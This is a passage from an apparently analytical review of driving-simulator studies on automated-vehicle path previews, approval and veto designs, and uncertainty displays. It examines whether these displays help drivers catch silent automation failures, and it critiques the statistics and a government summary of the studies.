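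The simulated car had Level 4 automation, which needs no human to take over within its limits, so its drivers had no duty to supervise. If the car had been Level 2, the rejections in the other three groups would have been good supervision.

### Future positions drawn on the road

A preview that shows exactly where the car will be can also be checked by itself. Kondo, Narumi and colleagues tested one in a desktop simulator built around a game controller (*Basic study on future predicted position presentation method in automated driving system*, 2018). The project's final report, Narumi's *Research on The Method for Evoking Sense of Agency Over Autonomous Driving* (2019), describes an experiment with this display.

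The preview was an augmented reality head-up display that drew at least three outlines of the car on the road ahead, at equal time intervals. The outlines moved closer together when the car planned to brake. Twelve people each drove with no preview, with the outlines, and with a version that kept the outlines visible for a while after the driver intervened, so that drivers could compare their own action with what the car would have done. The participants also had to keep playing a visual search game on a tablet.

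The course had five red lights, ten curves and three obstacles, and the car failed at two lights, two curves and one obstacle. Without the outlines, drivers often braked for red lights where the car would have stopped anyway. The rate of these unneeded interventions differed significantly between the three conditions (p < 0.05, Fisher's exact test). Narumi reports no other significant difference in interventions.

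The red-light result is plausible, because a driver can see whether the last outline is in front of the stop line or beyond it, while a curve has no such mark. But three kinds of scene, each with sound and failed versions, give six possible comparisons. If the researchers tested all six, the chance of at least one significant result by luck would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

The result may not apply to a head-down display either. An outline shown on the road 10 meters past the stop line is plainly in the wrong place, but from a distance, the same error would hardly show on a small cluster picture.

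### Asking for approval or allowing a veto

A carmaker can let drivers approve or cancel a maneuver, as some production cars do, instead of reassuring them about it. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) compared these two options in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, using 40 drivers in a moving-base simulator. The car came up behind a queue at 20 km/h while traffic in the next lane moved at 60 km/h. A small dashboard screen, accompanied by a sound, showed either a request to approve a lane change with a button or a notice that the car would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver pressed the button to cancel.

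Drivers trusted and accepted the approval version more because they could check the next lane before letting the car change lanes. But they liked both versions less than two others in which the car never changed lanes by itself. Muslim, Kiu Leung and Itoh similarly found in *Design and evaluation of cooperative human–machine interface for changing lanes* that drivers accepted more cooperative designs less, even though these designs improved drivers' interaction with the system and their performance.

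How often drivers press the button is a poor way to judge the two versions. In the veto version, the maneuver goes ahead if the driver does nothing, so a low veto rate can mean that drivers agreed with the maneuver or that they missed the announcement.

A high approval rate is ambiguous too. In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), 27 people rode behind slow vans on a simulated country road. The car proposed overtaking 18 times per person. Drivers approved with either a button on a 17-inch center touchscreen or the turn-signal stalk, and they could first move the car sideways within its lane to see past the van.

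Participants approved 97.7% of the proposals (about 475 of 486), but they usually checked the road first, moving over to look in 83% of cases. They took an average of 6.9 seconds to respond with the stalk and 14.3 seconds with the touchscreen. Still, five of the approved overtakes, or about 1 in 95, ended in a collision or forced an oncoming car to slow down. This happened even though participants knew that the researchers were watching how they decided.

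The control used to approve the maneuver also affected how much drivers watched the road. Between the proposal and the start of the overtake, they spent 97% of the time looking at the road ahead when they used the steering wheel and stalk, compared with 77% when they used the touchscreen. A touchscreen button is therefore a poor choice if approval is meant to make the driver check the oncoming lane. More than half of the participants still preferred the touchscreen for approving the maneuver.

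### Better judgment or just fewer interventions?

A fall in unneeded interventions can have two causes. Drivers may have become better at telling sound plans from wrong ones, or they may have become more reluctant to intervene at all. An experiment in which the car is always right can't separate them, as these invented rates show:

| | Driver intervenes when the plan is sound | Driver intervenes when the plan is wrong |
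|---|---|---|
| No preview | 60% | 90% |
| Preview that only persuades | 20% | 57% |
| Preview that informs | 20% | 90% |

The 57% comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions. In this model, drivers intervene when their impression of danger passes a threshold, and d′ measures how well they can tell sound plans from unsound ones. The persuasive preview raises the threshold but leaves d′ at 1.03, while the informative preview raises d′ to 2.12. Both previews cut interventions on sound plans from 60% to 20%, so a study that tested only sound plans would not distinguish them.

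Persuasion could still be worthwhile if wrong plans were rare enough, but it looks like a bad trade for overtaking even if only one plan in 1,000 is wrong. At that rate, the persuasive preview prevents about 400 unneeded interventions per 1,000 plans and lets an extra 0.33 wrong plans go ahead, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is less than about 1,200 times as bad as an unneeded intervention. A driver who needlessly rejects an overtake early usually spends a few more minutes behind a truck, while a missed error could mean a head-on crash.

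A spoken explanation can persuade drivers not to intervene. Hock, Kraus and colleagues tested this in *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving* with 38 people in virtual reality headsets. The car followed a slow vehicle through fog that gradually cleared, and participants earned more money if they took over and passed it. Some heard a voice explain why the car wasn't overtaking, some also saw a virtual co-driver in the passenger seat, and some got no explanation, but none saw a preview on a screen.

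Drivers took over after 69 seconds on average without an explanation and after 155 seconds with the voice alone, although the voice didn't measurably increase their trust in the car. The researchers calculated that passing safely required 635 meters of visibility. At 200 meters, 92% of the drivers without an explanation took over to pass, compared with 29% of those who heard the voice, so the voice prevented a lot of dangerous driving.

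But the voice still advised against overtaking when visibility reached 800 and then 1,100 meters. About 35% of the drivers in the voice-only group were still waiting at 800 meters, and most of these never passed, even though it cost them money. The groups were small, but the results are consistent with the voice persuading drivers without improving their judgment, since they followed its advice when it was sound and some kept following it when it was too cautious.

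The Tokyo experiment comes closest to a proper test because it included obstacles that the car failed to handle. Drivers encountered only 12 of these in each condition, so the lack of a reported difference doesn't show that they remained equally alert with the preview. Even a drop in interventions from 10 of 12 without the preview to 6 of 12 with it would not have been statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.19).

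Every overtake in the Ulm fog study was safe, and drivers had only a limited way to check the display. When a car emerged from the fog where the screen had shown it, they could tell that the radar had detected that car, but not whether it would detect the next one. If the radar had missed an oncoming vehicle, the screen would have shown an empty lane, and the group that rejected only 18% of the overtakes might well have let their own car pull out.

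A small change to the experiment would test this. On a stretch without overtaking, a car that the screen never showed could come out of the fog and pass safely in the other lane. If the bird's-eye view helps drivers judge the system, those who have just seen it fail to show a car should reject the next overtake much more often.

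## Can people tell a wrong planned path from a right one?

In *Is my AV crashing?*, Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023) tested only whether drivers can recognize a bad plan. Their online experiment in Australia showed 394 licensed drivers still photos of traffic with the car's planned path drawn on the road, as it would look on an augmented reality head-up display. A green path meant that the car would accelerate or keep its speed, yellow that it would cruise, and red that it would brake. Some photos also had blue boxes around the road users, signs and traffic lights that the car had detected.

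The same scene could appear with a safe path or with one that led to a crash. Participants answered the question "Is human intervention required in the scenario above?" and then rated the car and the display. They answered correctly 87% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. They answered faster but made more mistakes when the path was unsafe.

| | Safe path | Unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
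| Average time to answer | 6.0 s | 4.8 s |
| Trust in the car (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 2.24 |
| Ease of use of the display (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 4.53 |
| Usefulness of the display (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.76 |

Swain and colleagues suggest that the sight of an imminent crash made people rush. Another explanation is that answering "no" takes more searching than answering "yes". Someone can answer "yes" as soon as they find one road user in the car's way, but has to check the whole scene before answering "no". A person who overlooks a pedestrian will also answer "no", which is a mistake only if the path is unsafe. If this is right, people made the mistakes because they didn't see the hazard, and a driver with more time to think would still make them.

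Either way, the 87% averages a higher rate for safe paths and a lower one for unsafe paths. For example, if half the paths were unsafe and people judged 92% of the safe ones correctly, they identified 82% of the unsafe ones.

### Which answers count toward the 87%?

The 3,151 answers in the analysis probably include practice answers, with one missing. Each of the 394 people did two practice trials before the six photos, which would make 3,152 answers in total. The six photos alone would give only 2,364.

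This could affect the result, because people in the practice trials were told when they were wrong and could continue only after choosing the right answer. The retries do not seem to count as extra answers, since that would have pushed the total above 3,152. But a retry may have replaced the original wrong answer. If so, all 788 practice answers would be correct, all 411 wrong answers would come from the six real photos, and the success rate on those photos would be about 83% (1,952 of 2,363).

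The difference is small enough that the main finding survives. Most people could read the drawing.

### Why the photos were easier than driving

Before the test, every participant saw an example of a safe path and an unsafe one, and learned that they should answer "yes" if a path was unsafe. A driver gets no such prompt and may not be looking at the path at all.

The experiment also had no group without the path. Such a group would have had little information to judge by, since a still photo of a pedestrian in the road looks the same whether or not the car is about to brake. In a moving car, a driver without a preview can feel that the car isn't slowing down. The experiment therefore shows that people can understand a planned path, but not that they catch more errors with it than by watching the road.

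Participants could look at each photo for as long as they liked. They took 4.8 seconds on average to respond to an unsafe path, which is longer than the 4.2 seconds the driver had before needing to brake in the example of the broken-down van. The comparison is rough because the measured time includes moving the cursor and clicking. Participants were also seeing each scene for the first time, while a driver would have been watching the road and might already have noticed the van.

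The large difference in trust adds little separate evidence, because one of the three statements people rated was "I trust the vehicle to avoid an unsafe manoeuvre ahead". Anyone who has just concluded that the car is about to crash will disagree with that. The ratings show that people understood the picture, which is a much weaker form of calibrated trust than staying alert after hundreds of good paths.

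Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, staged six silent failures in a moving simulator and showed the planned path on a simulated windshield. Drivers who saw the path trusted the car more than drivers with no display, even though the car failed in all six events.

The blue boxes did not measurably change accuracy, speed or trust in the photo experiment. This is unsurprising, because the boxes were the same whether the path was safe or unsafe, so they could not help people tell which it was. Boxes could help if they marked only the road users the car had detected, because a missing box would show that the car had failed to detect someone. In a study by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw boxes of this kind without a path rated their own situation awareness higher than drivers with no display did.

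The Australian video experiment on stress, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving*, is probably not independent support, because it had the same number of participants as the photo experiment and the same average age (28.24 years).

### What if only one plan in 1,000 is wrong?

About half the paths in the photos were unsafe, but nearly all plans on the road are sound, so an accuracy of 87% means something different there.

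If one plan in 1,000 is wrong, and drivers judge 87% of wrong plans and 87% of sound plans correctly, then out of 100,000 plans they would catch 87 of the 100 wrong ones. They would also misjudge 13% of the 99,900 sound ones, which makes 12,987 false alarms. Only 87 of their 13,074 decisions to intervene would be right, or about 1 in 150. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and the assumed 87% is generous for wrong plans, since participants made more mistakes on those.

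| Share of plans that are wrong | Share of "intervene" judgments that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (roughly as in the photos) | 87% |
| 1 in 20 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% (about 1 in 150) |

On a trip with 20 maneuvers, drivers would object to two or three sound ones. They would not put up with this for long, and would soon learn to ignore their doubts.

In signal detection theory, the model of yes-or-no decisions from the previous section, judging 87% of both right and wrong plans correctly corresponds to a d′ of 2.25. In this model, if drivers with that ability became selective enough about intervening that half their interventions were justified, they would catch only about 5% of the wrong plans.

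The calculation assumes that the driver judges each plan once, from a single picture. A real driver can look again a second later and see whether the car has started to brake, which should make the judgment easier. Some errors are also obvious, such as a path that runs into a concrete barrier, and drivers could catch most of those without many false alarms. A path that passes a cyclist half a meter too close would be much harder to judge.

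### Watching for something that almost never happens

The calculation also doesn't account for drivers becoming less attentive over time. Swain and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which 22 people monitored an automated car and watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections. Over 40 minutes, the share of hazards they detected fell by more than 30%, and they reacted more slowly. A 30% drop would reduce the 87% to about 61%.

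Fatigue and boredom explain only some missed failures. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues point out in *Automation Transparency* that people can miss failures even if they trust the system to the right degree and divide their attention sensibly. A driver with something else to do can reasonably check a very reliable car less often, but is then less likely to be checking when a rare failure occurs. Earlier research they cite also suggests that people detect a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer.

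An experiment with many wrong paths keeps participants more alert than a real car would, but one with realistic error rates would need a very large number of drives. If one plan in 1,000 were wrong and each trip had 20 maneuvers, a participant would see one error about every 50 trips.

### What an uncertainty display could add

Drivers would have an easier job if the car showed them which plans to check more closely. Suppose the software marks 5% of its plans as uncertain, and these include 80% of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 plans, 5,000 would be marked and 80 of those would be wrong, or about 1 in 63 instead of 1 in 1,000. With the same 87% accuracy as before, about 1 in 10 decisions to intervene on a marked plan would be right.

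The other 20 wrong plans, the silent failures, would be among the 95,000 unmarked ones. A driver who checked only the marked plans would miss all 20, so the display helps only if drivers keep watching when a plan is unmarked.

Whether this works also depends on which plans the software marks. If it marked plans at random, 5% of the wrong plans would be marked, and the display would be useless even if people understood it perfectly.

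### Choosing a sign for doubt

In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (2018), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues looked for a graphic code that people could understand without training. They showed 46 people still images of a road with graphics laid over it, as on an augmented reality head-up display. Half the participants saw overlays about steering, and the other half saw bars across the road about braking and accelerating. The graphics varied in 11 ways, including color, size, transparency, sharpness and how fast they flashed. For each of the 11, participants sorted three images by urgency.

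Color worked best. The images went from blue through purple to red, and people put them in the same order almost every time. The consistency score was 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed, where 1 means that everyone chose the same order and random sorting would give about 0.5. People also liked color most, rating it 83 out of 100 for steering and 79 for speed. Transparency was second for steering at 68, and no other option for speed scored above 60.

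But the participants sorted the images by urgency rather than uncertainty, because the researchers changed the wording after people in pilot tests struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. The results show that red looks more urgent than blue, which is useful for a warning, but they don't show that people would take a red path to mean that the car's plan is uncertain.

The change of wording also reversed the meaning of some visual codes. On maps, pale or blurred symbols usually mean uncertain data, but most of Kunze's participants sorted stronger colors and sharper edges as more urgent. Fading out the uncertain part of a path line could therefore make it look less urgent where the driver should pay more attention.

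In the Australian photos, a red path meant that the car would brake, which is what a driver wants to see when a pedestrian is crossing. If red means doubt in another car, someone who switches between the two could see the warning and feel reassured, thinking the car was about to brake.

The sorting task was also easier than reading a display in traffic. Participants saw all three colors side by side, while a driver sees one at a time and has to decide whether it is purple or already red. Kunze and colleagues add that sunlight could make some of the graphics unsuitable and that colors may mean different things in other cultures.

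### Twelve designs and no clear winner

In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) at Ulm University tested uncertainty colors on moving paths. In their first experiment, 280 people in the United States watched a simulated city drive of about two minutes. A simulated augmented reality windshield display drew the car's own path and the predicted paths of other vehicles. The 12 designs combined three shapes (a line, a double line and a widening cone) with or without color and with or without fading. A thirteenth group saw no paths.

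None of the designs differed significantly from the version without paths in trust, perceived safety, mental workload or situation awareness. Fading made the car's behavior harder to understand (p = 0.006). Color had no clear effect on its own and mattered only in certain combinations with shape and fading. The researchers nevertheless conclude in the abstract that color conveys uncertainty best, and they chose a colored line for their next experiment, partly because of earlier work such as Kunze's.

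With only about 21 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A more basic reason to expect no effect is that viewers couldn't use the colors to tell whether one plan was more doubtful than another. In this simulation, the line always went from blue near the car to red at the far end, because predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach.

### The same drive looked better with a display

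The second experiment used a recording of a real drive of almost seven minutes, with paths calculated by planning and prediction software. Another 238 people in the United States each watched one of four versions, which showed no paths, the car's own path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, or both. Again, a simulated windshield display showed the paths as lines ranging from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

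People who saw the car's own path reported higher trust (3.71 against 3.41 out of 5, p = 0.004) and found it slightly clearer what the car would do next (5.10 against 4.90 out of 7). Mental workload and overall situation awareness did not differ significantly. According to the abstract, showing the predicted paths of other vehicles also improved perceived safety, but the results section shows no significant difference.

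The experiment can't show what the uncertainty colors contributed, because every path had them. That would have required a comparison with a plain, single-color line. One participant wrote that the colors raised doubts about whether the car could do the job. Such doubts might be appropriate, but only if the car really was having difficulty at the time.

Trust rose in this experiment, although the color scheme was similar to the blue-to-pink path that lowered trust in the earlier Ulm video experiment. The uncertainty colors may therefore not explain the earlier drop. Traffic may explain the difference, since the earlier video showed a busy city center and this one showed a calmer town.

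The ratings of the car's driving are more worrying, because seeing the predicted paths of other vehicles made the driving look more competent. All four groups watched the same drive, but people who saw the paths rated the car's steering about 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among those who saw no paths. They also rated its braking and acceleration higher. A human had done the driving, because the researchers wanted to save the car's computing power for recording data.

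If a display can do this when the car drives well, it might also do so when the car makes mistakes. Colley and colleagues did not test this, since participants never had to identify an error. They acknowledge that testing calibration would require cars of differing ability, to see whether people trust the worse ones less.

### A heartbeat on the instrument cluster

*Automation Transparency* reports a driving simulator test of an uncertainty display, an animated heartbeat on the instrument cluster. A number next to it ranged from 50 beats per minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog. The display showed how uncertain the automation was but not the car's next maneuver, so it was not a preview. The 34 participants, half of whom had the display, rode for 20 minutes on a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a Level 3 car while doing a visual search task on a tablet.

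Drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less when visibility was poor. They also looked at the road more and did less of the search task. Drivers without it did not change their trust with visibility, even though they could see the same fog. They may not have realized that fog impairs the car's sensors as well as human eyes, in which case the display worked by showing them how the fog affected the car.

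At the end of the ride, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would have collided. Drivers with the heartbeat did not take over significantly faster (2.1 seconds against 2.4), but they kept more distance. Their smallest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, against 1.6 in the other group. They had also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the ride.

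Drivers had to make an effort to get these benefits. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and they complained about having to watch it constantly. They also solved fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. For a later doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) developed a display for peripheral vision, which reduced both the number of checks and the effort drivers reported.

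A single number also doesn't show what the car is unsure about. A driver who sees 140 beats per minute can't tell whether to worry about the steering or the braking. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) mentions this weakness of abstract symbols and contrasts two other uncertainty displays. Beller and colleagues' simple symbol of an uncertain face raised trust, while Helldin and colleagues' bars lowered it. According to Colley and colleagues, takeovers improved in both experiments, with more time to collision for the face and faster responses for the bars. A change in trust is therefore a poor guide to whether an uncertainty display makes people safer.

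In the heartbeat experiment, the failure came after 40 seconds of thick fog, with the display at its maximum, and the car gave a warning. The benefits may therefore not extend to silent failures.

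## Do drivers with a preview take over in time when the plan is wrong?

Most of the Australian participants could recognize a bad plan in a photo, but on the road a driver also has to act before the car reaches the obstacle. Three teams have used driving simulators to test whether a preview helps drivers take over in time when the automation fails without warning. In Toyota's simulator, drivers avoided an obstacle the car had not detected much more often with a preview that was always on than with one that appeared only when the plan changed. In a US study, showing the planned path on the windshield reportedly improved takeovers as well. In a Chinese study, a similar path made no detectable difference to takeovers, although drivers who saw it trusted the car more.

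Silent failures also happen in everyday driving. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Real world use of automated driving systems and their safety consequences* covers 47 safety-critical events that occurred while drivers were using automation. In about six of them (13%), the automation neither reacted nor warned the driver.

### An obstacle that only the driver could see

The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver Interventions* (2024) summarizes the Toyota experiment, which Ono, Sasaki and colleagues published in 2019. The team included Kondo and Narumi, who had worked on the outlines drawn on the road in the Tokyo experiment. The simulator was a Lexus cabin inside a dome that moved and tilted.

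The preview was an icon of about 20 by 14 centimeters, shown in front of the driver where a head-up display would be. It showed the front of the car between two lane lines, with three pointers above it that marked the car's sideways position one, two and three seconds ahead. The pointers didn't line up with the real road as they would in augmented reality. The comparison group saw the same lane lines, with an arrow only when the planned path changed. Both displays added a yellow triangle when the car detected an object, 8.2 seconds before a collision.

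The drivers rode along a simulated urban expressway for about 20 minutes with their hands off the wheel. The researchers had told them that the automation had limits and that they should watch the traffic constantly and take over if necessary. The car overtook slower vehicles and steered around an object without trouble. Near the end of the ride, it failed to detect another object in its path.

Neither display changed at that point. The pointers stayed in a straight column, and the comparison group still saw two lane lines with nothing between them. But the two groups' results were quite different, and all three differences in the table are statistically significant (p < 0.05).

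| | Pointers always on | Arrow only when the plan changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided the object | 19 of 21 (90%) | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Average time to collision when hands reached the wheel | 4.02 s | 2.20 s |
| Average time to collision when the driver steered | 3.11 s | 2.02 s |

Starting a second earlier makes the swerve much gentler. For example, a driver who moves the car 2 meters sideways and straightens it again in t seconds, steering equally hard in each direction, needs a sideways acceleration of 4 × 2 / t². A driver who starts 3.11 seconds before reaching the object needs about 0.8 meters per second squared, and one who starts at 2.02 seconds needs 2.0. A driver who starts at one second needs 8, which is close to the limit of the tires' grip on a dry road.

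### Why did a picture that never changed help?

Both displays contained the same information, because an absent arrow also means that the car plans to drive straight on. But drivers with the arrow had to notice that something was missing, while drivers with the pointers could see a plan and compare it with the object ahead. Ono and colleagues favor this explanation, noting that the missing yellow triangle gave both groups the same hint and that the hint alone was evidently not enough.

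The timing suggests that drivers reacted before the display showed the planned path reaching the object. The farthest pointer showed the car's position three seconds ahead, so it reached the object only when the time to collision was three seconds. On average, drivers had their hands on the wheel a second before that. They had already watched the car steer around an object, and some probably reacted because the pointers hadn't started to lean when they should have.

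The pointers may also have kept drivers more involved. The researchers based the display on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's argument that people feel responsible for an action if a matching thought came just before it, even if they did nothing themselves. A driver who sees the pointers lean left and then feels the car move left might feel partly in charge of the maneuver and stay ready to steer. The experiment did not test whether the drivers felt this way.

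A path display has a more obvious advantage when the car slowly drifts out of its lane. Spiessl proposed one for that situation in a Munich thesis because drivers found such errors particularly hard to notice. With the display, drivers can see the line leave the lane a few seconds before the car does. Errors were harder to notice in Toyota's test because the pointers looked exactly as they had for most of the ride.

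### How solid is the Toyota result?

Each driver experienced only one silent failure, so the comparison rests on 44 events. The difference in avoidance is significant under a test designed for small samples (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.017), but it is sensitive to exclusions. Ono and colleagues excluded four drivers because of abnormal values, three with the pointers and one with the arrow. In the worst case, those three would have crashed and the fourth would not. Then 19 of 24 drivers with the pointers and 14 of 24 with the arrow would have avoided a crash, and the difference would no longer be significant (p = 0.21). Nothing suggests that this happened.

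All 48 participants worked for the company, 41 were men, and none had any task besides watching the road. A driver who was reading a message would have benefited less from the pointers.

A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group driving without a display. It shows that constant pointers worked better than an occasional arrow, but not that either worked better than no display. The arrow may even have done harm if Toyota's drivers waited for it, as the Toronto drivers whose display included takeover requests tended to wait for the request.

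Hand position matters too. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better*, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that after a silent failure, drivers holding the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off it. The car in that experiment drifted toward the edge of its lane, so the times don't transfer directly to an obstacle. But the 4.8-second gap is several times the 1.1-second difference in steering time between Toyota's two groups. Part of the pointers' benefit was that people got their hands to the wheel sooner, and that part would disappear for anyone already holding it.

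### A misread summary

Of the 23 drivers shown the arrow, 13 (56.5%) avoided the object, as did 19 of 21 (90.5%) in another group. The US Department of Transportation mistook these success rates for reductions in collisions, stating that the displays reduced collisions "by 56-90 percent". No group drove without a display, so there was no baseline for measuring a reduction.

With the arrow, 10 of 23 drivers crashed (43%), compared with 2 of 21 (10%) with the pointers. The crash rate was 78% lower with the pointers, but the uncertainty is large because there were so few crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 11% to 95%.

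The US Department of Transportation also reports an "82.7 percent faster reaction time" with the pointers. This comes from dividing 4.02 by 2.20, but those figures are the seconds left before the collision when drivers' hands reached the wheel, not reaction times. If reaction time is measured from when the yellow triangle should have appeared, 8.2 seconds before the collision, drivers took 4.2 seconds to reach the wheel with the pointers and 6.0 seconds with the arrow, a reduction of about 30%.

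The experiment showed a large difference between a cheap arrow and a display that is always on, which matters to a carmaker choosing between them. Someone who reads only the summary could miss this difference and conclude that any trajectory display prevents at least half of all collisions.

### A planned path on the windshield

Testing whether a preview is better than none requires a group without one. Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied how such a projection affects takeovers in silent failures. *Walking the Line*, an earlier abstract from Jung's laboratory at Kennesaw State University, appears to describe the same project. People in a driving simulator monitored an automated car, either with or without an augmented reality head-up display of its planned route.

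Wang and colleagues briefly report that the projected path improved takeover responses, but they don't specify whether drivers took over sooner, crashed less often or both. These are different benefits, since a driver can take the wheel sooner and still hit the obstacle.

Still, the direction of the result helps with the gap in Toyota's design. If drivers do better with a path than with no display, it is less likely that the pointers succeeded only because the arrow was bad. The displays differ, though, because a path drawn on the road visibly runs into the obstacle, whereas Toyota's drivers had to connect an icon with what they saw on the road.

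### Six failures in one drive

Wang and colleagues also included a group with no display and staged a wider range of failures. Their 48 drivers, who were 28 years old on average, supervised a Level 2 car on a city route. All owned a car with driver assistance or were familiar with such systems.

Each driver used one of four versions of a simulated augmented reality head-up display. One group of 12 saw no graphics. Another saw labeled boxes around the objects the car had detected. A third saw the planned path, a half-transparent green line covering the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for the car's safety margin. The last group saw both the boxes and the path. When the car failed, the display left out the box for the hazard, drew the path through the hazard, or did both.

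In three of the six failures, the hazard was in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out or construction on the road ahead. In the other three, something hid the hazard, such as an advertising board with a pedestrian behind it. A path line is of limited use in those cases, because a straight line along an empty road looks sensible until the pedestrian steps out, unless the driver has already considered that someone might be there.

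The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether or how early drivers took over. Hazard visibility and time of day had much larger effects. Drivers took over 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden. At night, they took over 0.59 seconds later than by day, and their odds of taking over in time were about one-fifteenth as high.

Drivers took over before the collision in 186 of the 218 recorded events (85%). However, 48 drivers with six events each should have given 288 events, so 70 are missing. The success rate over all 288 could be anywhere from 65%, if drivers failed to take over in every missing event, to 89%, if they succeeded in every one.

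More importantly, this experiment counted a takeover as a success whether or not it would have prevented the crash. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the event. The average takeover came 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes at 7 meters per second squared must start at least 1.0 seconds before the projected collision to stop short of a stationary obstacle. Many drivers who took over later than average would therefore have hit the obstacle unless they steered around it. Toyota's simulator let drivers complete the swerve, so its avoidance rate is a better measure of safety.

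The researchers also recorded takeovers outside the hazard events, called error takeovers, but they analyzed performance only by success and lead time. Without the error takeovers, the analysis can't show whether a display made drivers better at recognizing wrong plans or just quicker to take over in general.

### More trust in a car that keeps failing

After every event, drivers rated their trust in the automation. Ratings averaged 46 points and ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 20.8 points higher. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly. The size of the increase is uncertain, with confidence intervals of about 2 to 29 points for the path and 8 to 34 for the combination.

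These differences are between groups, so they don't show that anyone's trust grew from one failure to the next. But drivers gave every rating right after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, in a drive with six such failures. It is hard to see why anyone should trust the car more for displaying a path that would hit a pedestrian.

A charitable explanation is that drivers who can see the plan may be more comfortable using the car because they feel they will notice its mistakes. In that case they trust the combination of car, display and driver, but the questionnaire counts this as trust in the automation. The feeling would be justified if the path helped them take over, but Wang and colleagues could not detect such a benefit.

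The less charitable explanation is that a visible plan makes any car look competent. This would fit the Ulm experiment, in which people rated the same human driver's steering more highly when they saw predicted paths. Drivers still adjusted their trust to the conditions, but those who had seen the path started from a higher level. Trust was about 8 points lower after hidden hazards than after visible ones, and about 8 points lower at night.

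### What does an indirect effect show?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped by raising situation awareness. Drivers with a display reported higher situation awareness than drivers without one, and drivers who reported higher situation awareness were more likely to take over in time. Multiplying the sizes of these two relationships gives an "indirect effect" of the display on takeovers, which was significant for all three displays.

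The same analysis estimates a direct effect, which is the display's influence on takeovers by any other route. The overall effect is the sum of the two. In the table below, zero means no effect, and positive numbers mean more successful takeovers.

| Compared with no display | Through self-rated awareness | By other routes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Planned path | +0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
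| Both | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

An increase of 0.33 on this scale would raise a driver's chance of taking over in time from 85% to roughly 91%. For the planned path, a negative direct effect of the same size cancels that gain, so the best estimate from these data is that the path made no difference to whether drivers took over. However, the direct effect is not statistically significant and could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.00 and +0.31.

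A display can produce this pattern without helping anyone take over in time. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers take over in time with or without the display. Without it, those who succeed rate their awareness at 5 and those who fail rate it at 3. With it, everyone feels better informed, so the ratings rise to 6 and 4. The display raises rated awareness, and drivers with higher ratings are more likely to have succeeded, both among those with the display and among those without it. The analysis therefore yields a large positive indirect effect. It also yields a negative direct effect that cancels the indirect one, because 80 drivers succeed either way.

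In the example, the drivers rate their own understanding afterwards, when they already know the outcome. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian will probably report having understood the situation, while someone who has just hit one probably won't. The high rating then results from the success, and isn't evidence that understanding caused it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

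The first step of the argument is better supported, because the researchers decided which display each driver got. A difference in self-rated awareness between the groups is therefore reasonable evidence that the display caused it. This step is still uncertain for the planned path, which raised awareness significantly in the analysis of indirect effects but not in the simpler comparison of the groups. In that comparison, only the boxes raised it significantly. To test the second step, researchers could pause the simulation before the hazard becomes critical and ask drivers what is happening, as Kunze and colleagues did in the heartbeat experiment.

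### Too few drivers to rule out a benefit

The experiment also doesn't establish that the path is useless. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect if one exists, was only 43% for a medium-sized effect of the display, though it was above 85% for a large one.

The experiment could have missed a realistic and worthwhile benefit. It would have needed about 200 events per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in successful takeovers from 80% to 90%, but each of the four groups had at most 72. Even more events would be needed in practice because an alert driver tends to do well in all six events, so six events from one driver provide less information than one event from each of six drivers.

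### Why the experiments may disagree

The Toyota drivers with pointers were compared with a group in which only 57% avoided the object, which left plenty of room for improvement. The arrow itself may have hindered that comparison group. In the Chinese experiment, most drivers took over whichever display they had, partly because a small movement of the wheel or brake counted as a success. A useful display therefore had less room to improve the results.

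The events also differed. Toyota's drivers could see an object on an expressway for several seconds, and the straight column of pointers made it obvious that the car would not avoid it. Half of the events in the Chinese study involved hidden hazards, and half of the drivers faced the events at night. The example of the broken-down van suggests that a preview helps mainly with hazards the driver has already seen. If so, averaging over all six events would make the benefit look smaller.

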